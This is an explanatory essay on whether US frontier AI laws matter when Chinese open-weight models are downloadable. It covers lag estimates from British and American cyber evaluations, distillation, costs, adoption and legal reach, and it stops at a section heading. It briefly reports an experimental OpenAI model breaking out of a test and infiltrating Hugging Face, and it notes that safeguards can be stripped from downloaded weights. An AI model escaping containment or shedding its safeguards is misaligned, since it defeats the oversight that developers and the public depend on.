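# The "but, China" argument: do US AI rules matter when Chinese open-weight models are freely available?

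## What is the "but, China" argument?

"But, China" is shorthand for a group of objections to strict US regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents argue that American rules cannot bind Chinese AI models that anyone can download, and that the rules would slow American companies until China takes the lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, calls this a "but China" bundle because the phrase covers several quite different beliefs about Chinese progress.

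Two models from mid-2026 illustrate the objection. On May 28 the American company Anthropic published *System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. The report covers pre-release tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, for the ability to automate AI research, and for serious misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions. A California law in force since January, SB 53, requires large developers to write down how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they have written, and publish summaries of their assessments with each new frontier model.

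Seven weeks later the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. It placed above the standard version of Opus 4.8 in a text ranking by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On July 27 Moonshot put the model itself online. Developers can now download it, modify it and run it on their own machines, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders.

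The two models differ more than their Arena ranking suggests. Arena records which answers people prefer, which is a poor measure of how much a model can help an attacker. On the simulated network, the most capable American models succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts, and CAISI found that K3 performed significantly worse. However, the testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to the public. Someone planning an attack in August 2026 would therefore have had to choose between a weaker model with few safeguards and a stronger one that its developer monitored.

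### Weights, safeguards and the frontier

Training a language model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model turns questions into useful answers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says the weights encode what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model if they also have enough compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A laptop can't run a model of K3's size, so many users go to a host, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller firms Together AI and Fireworks as examples.

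An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models in this way, as Rogin and Frankel explain in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. People often loosely call open-weight models "open source", although the developers seldom release the training data or code. Some open-weight models are not entirely free to use. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

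Four Chinese developers come up repeatedly in this debate: DeepSeek, whose models carry its own name; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes Qwen; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM. They have commercial reasons for giving away their models' weights. Sharma, for example, describes Qwen as a way to draw users into Alibaba's paid cloud business.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers do and ban those who abuse the service. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, only the trained refusals remain, and that person can remove them too. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, noted in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well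 it resists manipulation through prompts.

Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated the AI platform Hugging Face, the platform first used commercial American models to investigate. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

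A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Which models qualify keeps changing, but legislators need a fixed definition. California and New York count a model as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As developers learn to do more with less compute, a model could be among the most capable and still fall below this threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether to change the definition.

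Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is a cheap way to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. A White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot did this for its latest model. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China rejects the charge of unfair distillation.

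### What American frontier rules ask of developers

The rules in dispute are mostly state laws. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) closely resembles New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Both laws place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above a compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

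| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, review it yearly | The same |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model; send the state regular summaries on internal use | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
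| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; an anonymous internal channel | No such section |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework Anthropic published under SB 53 covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

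Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet. The company chooses its own thresholds, and it breaks the law by failing to publish or report, by ignoring its own framework or by misleading the public about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the approach "very light-touch". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a stronger approach in June 2026, with binding pre-release tests and government power to block unsafe models. People make the "but, China" argument against both kinds of rule, but the complaint about delay is much stronger when a regulator can stop a release than when a company must post a document on its website.

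### Two claims under one phrase

People who say "but, China" may mean that American rules are useless, or that they are harmful. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is the futility claim:

1. The dangers that the rules address come from what a capable model lets its users do.
2. Chinese open-weight models offer the same capabilities, or soon will.
3. Rules for American developers do not stop anyone from downloading those models and removing their safeguards.
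4. People who want to do harm will use whichever capable model obstructs them least.
5. Therefore, American rules do not reduce the danger.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to making this argument in Hall's article. He argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities.

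The length of "soon" in the second premise matters a lot, because if an open copy arrives six months after the American original, defenders have had six months to prepare. The first premise is also narrower than the laws, which also cover risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Moonshot's releases don't make an American laboratory's unreleased system easier to control.

SB 53 allows for a limited form of this reasoning. Under the law, a risk does not count as catastrophic if the model merely gives out information that the public can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a library book. This exemption reflects the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. But it applies only where the other source is not a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model, so an American developer cannot claim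 it by showing that Kimi K3 gives out the same information. New York's law has the same clause.

The second claim is the lost-lead claim:

1. Safety rules cost developers time, money and staff.
2. American developers would bear these costs and their Chinese competitors would not.
3. The American lead is short enough for the resulting delay to use it up.
4. Therefore, under such rules, Chinese developers would overtake American ones.

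Amodei applies a version of the argument to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This version leaves room for rules that slow development by less than that lead. Opponents of regulation usually draw the stronger conclusion that the US should not slow down at all.

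Critics dispute all three premises. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes the first and third, estimating that rules like SB 53 add about one per cent to the cost of training a model, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute the second, pointing out that China already requires a security assessment before a public AI service can launch. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only a forecast. It is a reason to reject a rule only if a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the rule reduces. Many people on both sides seem to assume something like this.

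"Lead" can also mean different things. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models. That kind of leadership means supplying the technology the world builds on, and a country could lose it while still having the most capable closed models.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose Chinese open-weight models are as good as American ones at helping to design a pathogen, and the rules under debate add one per cent to training costs. The rules then do nothing to prevent that misuse, but the United States keeps its lead. Now suppose that no open-weight model will reach some dangerous ability for a year, and that Congress orders American laboratories to stop work for two years while Chinese ones carry on. The order keeps that ability from becoming available for the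 first year, but the United States probably loses its lead.

The two claims are somewhat in tension. As Chinese open-weight models get closer to the American frontier, the case that US rules are futile gets stronger, but there is less of a lead to lose. If the American lead is long, comparable Chinese models arrive late, so rules have time to work and developers can tolerate some delay. The claims are most plausible together when the lead is short but still worth having. Whether that is true today is largely a question of measurement.

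Legislators therefore face a dilemma. Rules for American firms alone may leave the danger in place and also cause the country to lose its lead, while having no rules leaves the danger unmanaged, wherever the models come from. If the futility claim is right, people can get dangerous capabilities without safeguards. That weakens the case for regulating American developers, but it doesn't show that the country needs no policy at all. Rogin and Frankel found that most US officials see the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a threat but cannot agree on a response. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the federal government's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models.

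### From SB 1047 to Kimi K3

The argument's first big test over frontier AI came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to hold companies liable if their AI tools caused severe harm. AI entrepreneurs and researchers warned in an open letter that the bill would let "places like China take the lead". Catherine Thorbecke replied in the Taipei Times that China was advancing rapidly despite heavy-handed oversight, and that technology companies had used the same argument against regulation long before the AI boom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, he accepted the need for safety protocols and asked for rules with a firmer empirical basis. An expert group then wrote a report, and SB 53, a much narrower law, followed in September 2025.

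In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and published its weights. Qian thinks many people are in some way still living in the "DeepSeek shock". In its AI Action Plan that year, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's lagged behind the best American ones. In November Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Stanford HAI, a university institute, however, wrote that Chinese models, especially the open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even passed their counterparts elsewhere.

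Events in the summer of 2026 bore on both claims. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as AI without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence, but training a model takes far longer than a day, so the order can at most have influenced the launch. The department later reversed the Fable 5 ban. Kimi K3 was released on July 16 and within a day replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, as The Wire China (2026) reported. On July 17 President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Officials in Washington began to consider sanctions and other restrictions on Chinese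 models, and more than 230 technology companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Amodei did not sign the letter but also rejected a ban, and in a July statement of Anthropic's position asked instead for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

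## How capable are Chinese open-weight models, and how widely are they used?

Evaluators usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They give a new Chinese model a set of tasks, find the earlier closed model that scored about the same, and count the time between the two releases. If a Chinese model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, its capability lag on those tasks is four months. Estimates published in 2026 range from about three to ten months, which is wide enough to support different positions in the debate.

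The method gives the age of the American model that a Chinese developer has already caught up with. It can't predict how long the next step will take.

### The British and American tests

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how many months open-weight models trail the frontier in carrying out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI thought most likely to lead among open-weight models. Both attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and eight normally take an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, then ten at The Last Ones, a simulated company network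 of about 20 machines on which an attacker must complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was then almost seven months old. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

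Measured between the midpoints of the old and new ranges, the lag fell from eight months to five and a half. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured overstates this trend in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, where he says that what took ten months now takes four, and that soon there will be no gap at all. He compares the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. Part of the new range also reflects the timing of Anthropic's releases. Opus 4.5 came out in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so a Chinese model's lag is three months longer if it matches only Opus 4.5.

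DeepSeek's worst result, on the simulated network, falls outside the range. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore be at least seven months, and is probably longer.

AISI said it did not tune its test set-up for the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The network tests used only a few scenarios, none with active defenders, and a model can stall in them either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other fields, such as biology, and said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

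The American agency CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in more fields, using nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, in cyber offence, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the problem is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a problem. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a problem that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

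By this measure, V4 Pro was on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report had put it level with models only two months old. But in its technical report, DeepSeek described itself as three to six months behind, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*.

CAISI's chart also shows the gap between the two countries' models widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this, noting that an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to dominate. Still, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes the results harder to rig. Its next major assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was also more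 favorable to the Chinese side. It found the model's overall ability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2.

| Chinese model | Test | Closest earlier American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
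| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two institutes reported the results of their joint test of Kimi K3 as scores, not as a lag in months. The main part of the test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that those American models are unnamed. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI reports that the American models achieved this on 20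 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Both institutes call the K3 results preliminary, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Still, K3 was probably weaker at hacking than Opus 4.8, the model it beat in Arena's text ranking. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% when CAISI ran ExploitBench for its GLM-5.2 assessment, though that run isn't strictly comparable with the K3 run (GLM-5.2 got 21.4% in one and about 24% in the other).

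### Why the figures differ

How capable Chinese open-weight models are depends largely on the task. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called GLM-5.2 "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and concluded that the US could not risk slowing its companies down (Chen and Soni, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*). His comparison was right for exam-style questions, and perhaps too cautious. In CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, and in mathematics the two were within a few points of each other. But these tests are close to saturated, so they can no longer separate good models from better ones. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

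PortBench is also private, which matters at least as much because developers can train on published questions, sometimes without meaning to. In a comparison made before GLM-5.2 came out, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

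Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem with its own index. In October 2026 it rebuilt the index, putting 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers and giving more weight to long practical tasks. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one. The 12-point gap understates how far behind downloadable models were, because it is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised for early November but not yet published. The best models people could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, against 58 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro did lead all other models on one of the index's nine tests, a set of command-line tasks.

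A third source of disagreement is how much effort the evaluator puts into getting good results from a model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. Someone who spends weeks adapting an open-weight model to one purpose may get much better results than a tester using standard settings. CAISI also helped the American models by running them without their system-level safeguards, as in the Kimi K3 test. That is the right way to compare the two countries' progress, but it overstates the Chinese models' disadvantage when assessing the futility claim.

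The measured lag between American and Chinese models can also depend on whether an evaluator compares announcement dates or the dates when the American model went on general sale and anyone could download the Chinese one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to about forty vetted partners. Moonshot launched K3 eleven days before it put the weights online.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

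Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then compared the model with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic's researchers also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws and got a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

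Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test capable open-weight models, so it had reasons to publish an alarming result. The result is still striking, because AISI had said in July that it couldn't tell whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump, and one did so on at least this benchmark in under five months.

The Republican chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on China drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity and other critical areas (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The difference between six months and five is weak support for that conclusion. The leading American models had also improved in the meantime. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment, well below the 76.2% that the leading American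 models averaged in the joint test that month.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. The security company Irregular set it 13 multi-stage attacks, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it drew on code it had memorised in training. Closed models also do this, and it makes a model look better at discovering flaws than it is.

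In November two more companies published results in which Chinese models came close to closed ones or beat them. The Israeli firm A Security built new web applications with 14 flaws each, so that no model could have seen them before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test did not include Anthropic's models. The second firm, Vals, did include a top closed model, Daybreak, which OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. Daybreak averaged 81% on two simulated company networks and DeepSeek averaged 73%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

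The gap in general ability has changed less. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, takes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, to show that China is nowhere close to catching up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Epoch puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, and suggests that export controls and tighter defences against distillation could extend the lag to nine months. Qian and the House chairmen therefore may not disagree much about the length of the lag, though they do disagree about whether half a year is a lot.

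As of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models seem to trail the frontier by roughly half a year in general, by somewhat less in hacking, and by more on private tests of long, difficult work. None of the broad evaluations shows them level with the frontier. Evaluations cover biology much less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions more readily than American models do, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

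### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

If Chinese developers get much of their models' ability by training on the outputs of American models, their progress depends on American progress, and they might struggle to take the lead. That would weaken the lost-lead claim but have little effect on the futility claim, since a copied ability is just as useful to an attacker.

There is fairly good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract abilities from American models. The House Committee on Homeland Security writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. American companies can see such accounts in their own records, but outsiders mostly have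 to rely on the companies' descriptions of those records.

How much distillation contributes to Chinese models' capabilities is far less certain. The House chairmen say that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on it. Showing that would require knowing how good the models would have been without the American outputs, and the public evidence doesn't settle this. The evidence about particular models is often circumstantial. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

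The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links K3's benchmark results to Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained on those answers should do well on common benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. But K3's results would also make sense if Moonshot had focused on popular benchmarks and neglected hacking.

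Two results are hard to explain by copying alone. First, dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly a distillation of Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on vulnerabilities that the security researchers running the test had found themselves, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. Second, GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview. Z.ai could not have bought access to that model, and the public versions of its successors refuse much of the relevant work, so Z.ai presumably had to teach GLM-5.3 to write exploits by other means. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but Chinese developers clearly have skills and training methods of their own. Ahmed's forecast of a longer lag offers a partial test. If American defences against distillation improve and Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation was never the main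 reason they kept up.

### What the models cost

Evaluators disagree about GLM-5.2's ability, and press reports differ on its price. Axios said it cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, Chen and Soni said a sixth, and Hindustan Times said less than a tenth of the price of Fable 5. These figures can all be true because each compares GLM-5.2 with something different.

DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) from V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. But some models need many more tokens to finish the same job, so the cost per completed task is a more useful measure. AISI compared this cost for pairs of models, using only tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A full run at the simulated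 network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the Chinese models through other providers, so what it actually paid may have differed.

Chinese models' cost advantage shrinks when they are compared with small American models of similar ability. CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In September 2025, CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. Costs also vary widely among Chinese models. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents per flaw found, while GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model.

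### Who uses them

Nobody has a complete count of users, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without telling the developer. Downloads are the easiest thing to count, but one download may serve a million people or none. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Downloads don't depend only on capability, however. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released that November, yet in its first month it drew only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had drawn, and under 5% of those for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

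Scientific papers give a better view, because researchers have to report what they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. It used classifiers to separate these from papers that only mentioned a model. Papers that rely on a single model family are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen rose to 22%. Meta's Llama, once the standard American open-weight family, fell to 8.6%. DeepSeek and Kimi make headlines but accounted for only 3% and 0.1%.

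Much of this growth comes from China itself. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. But Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. The findings may differ because engagement can include discussing a model as well as using it. Dunivin's figures are the better guide to how widely researchers use these models.

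Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American adoption among software developers starts at similar rates after a release, but that American growth levels off sooner. They also found that Qwen and DeepSeek hardly appear in US patents, although researchers at American companies write about these models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from naming a Chinese model in a formal document. Companies may also be using these models less in products, and patents alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

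Some large American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its coding model on a Chinese one. Two House committees investigated both companies and the delivery platform DoorDash. The committees' chairmen acknowledge in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that such models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more room for customisation. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models by early July 2026. That ranking excludes customers who buy from Anthropic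 directly, and it came just after Anthropic had withdrawn its strongest models.

The most quoted statistic, that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models, misstates a guess by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado was speaking to The Economist in 2025 only about start-ups that pitched to the firm with open-source models, and guessed that there was an 80% chance that such a company was using a Chinese one. Casado later estimated that 20 to 30% of start-ups use open-source models, which would mean that 16 to 24% of all start-ups use Chinese ones. The 80% figure is one investor's impression of companies that sought funding, and it is now more than a year old.

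Chen and Soni report that worries about data security have held many American businesses back from using Chinese models. American hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI ease one of these worries, because a customer's data can stay on servers in the United States. But hosting doesn't fix flaws or biases in the model, and it adds another company between the developer in Beijing and the product's end user.

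Criminals also use the models. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

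## What can American law reach once weights are public?

Rules that bind only American developers don't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model and removing its safeguards. The futility claim depends on this being true of all American rules. But a model often passes through several companies besides its developer before anyone uses it, and many of those companies are in the United States and subject to its laws.

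A lender in Ohio might use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to assess loan applications and pay an American cloud company to host it. A criminal in another country might copy the same weights to a private server, remove the model's refusals and use it to break into corporate networks. Once the weights are public, US law can affect almost every stage of the lender's use but almost none of the criminal's.

| Stage | Who acts | Reach of US law when the developer is Chinese | What is lost once copies circulate |
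|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and its suppliers of chips, compute and data | Indirect, mainly through export controls | Controls can delay the next model but not undo this one |
| Release | The developer | State laws may apply on paper; fines are hard to collect | The developer cannot recall or correct every copy |
| Distribution | Download sites such as Hugging Face | New legislation could bind American sites; existing powers are doubtful | Copies remain on foreign sites and private drives |
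| Hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and others | Strong for American hosts, but the state frontier laws give them no duties | Users can switch to foreign hosts or their own machines |
| Building products | Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash | Strong, through liability and sector law | Buyers may not know which model a product contains |
| Final use | Anyone | Strong inside the US; abroad it depends on other governments | No developer or host sees private use |

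During training, American law reaches Chinese developers mostly through their suppliers. The Commerce Department recently tightened its rules for data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Ahmed's article in Tom's Hardware. American developers can also close accounts that Chinese companies use for distillation, but they often discover these accounts late. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

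Stout, who writes on law and economics, thinks export controls cause a delay at best. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule that reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term but led the affected companies to spend more on research. Even if the controls work better than he expects, they delay a model for both the lender and the criminal, and they have no effect on GLM-5.2, which both already have.

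### Do SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover Chinese developers?

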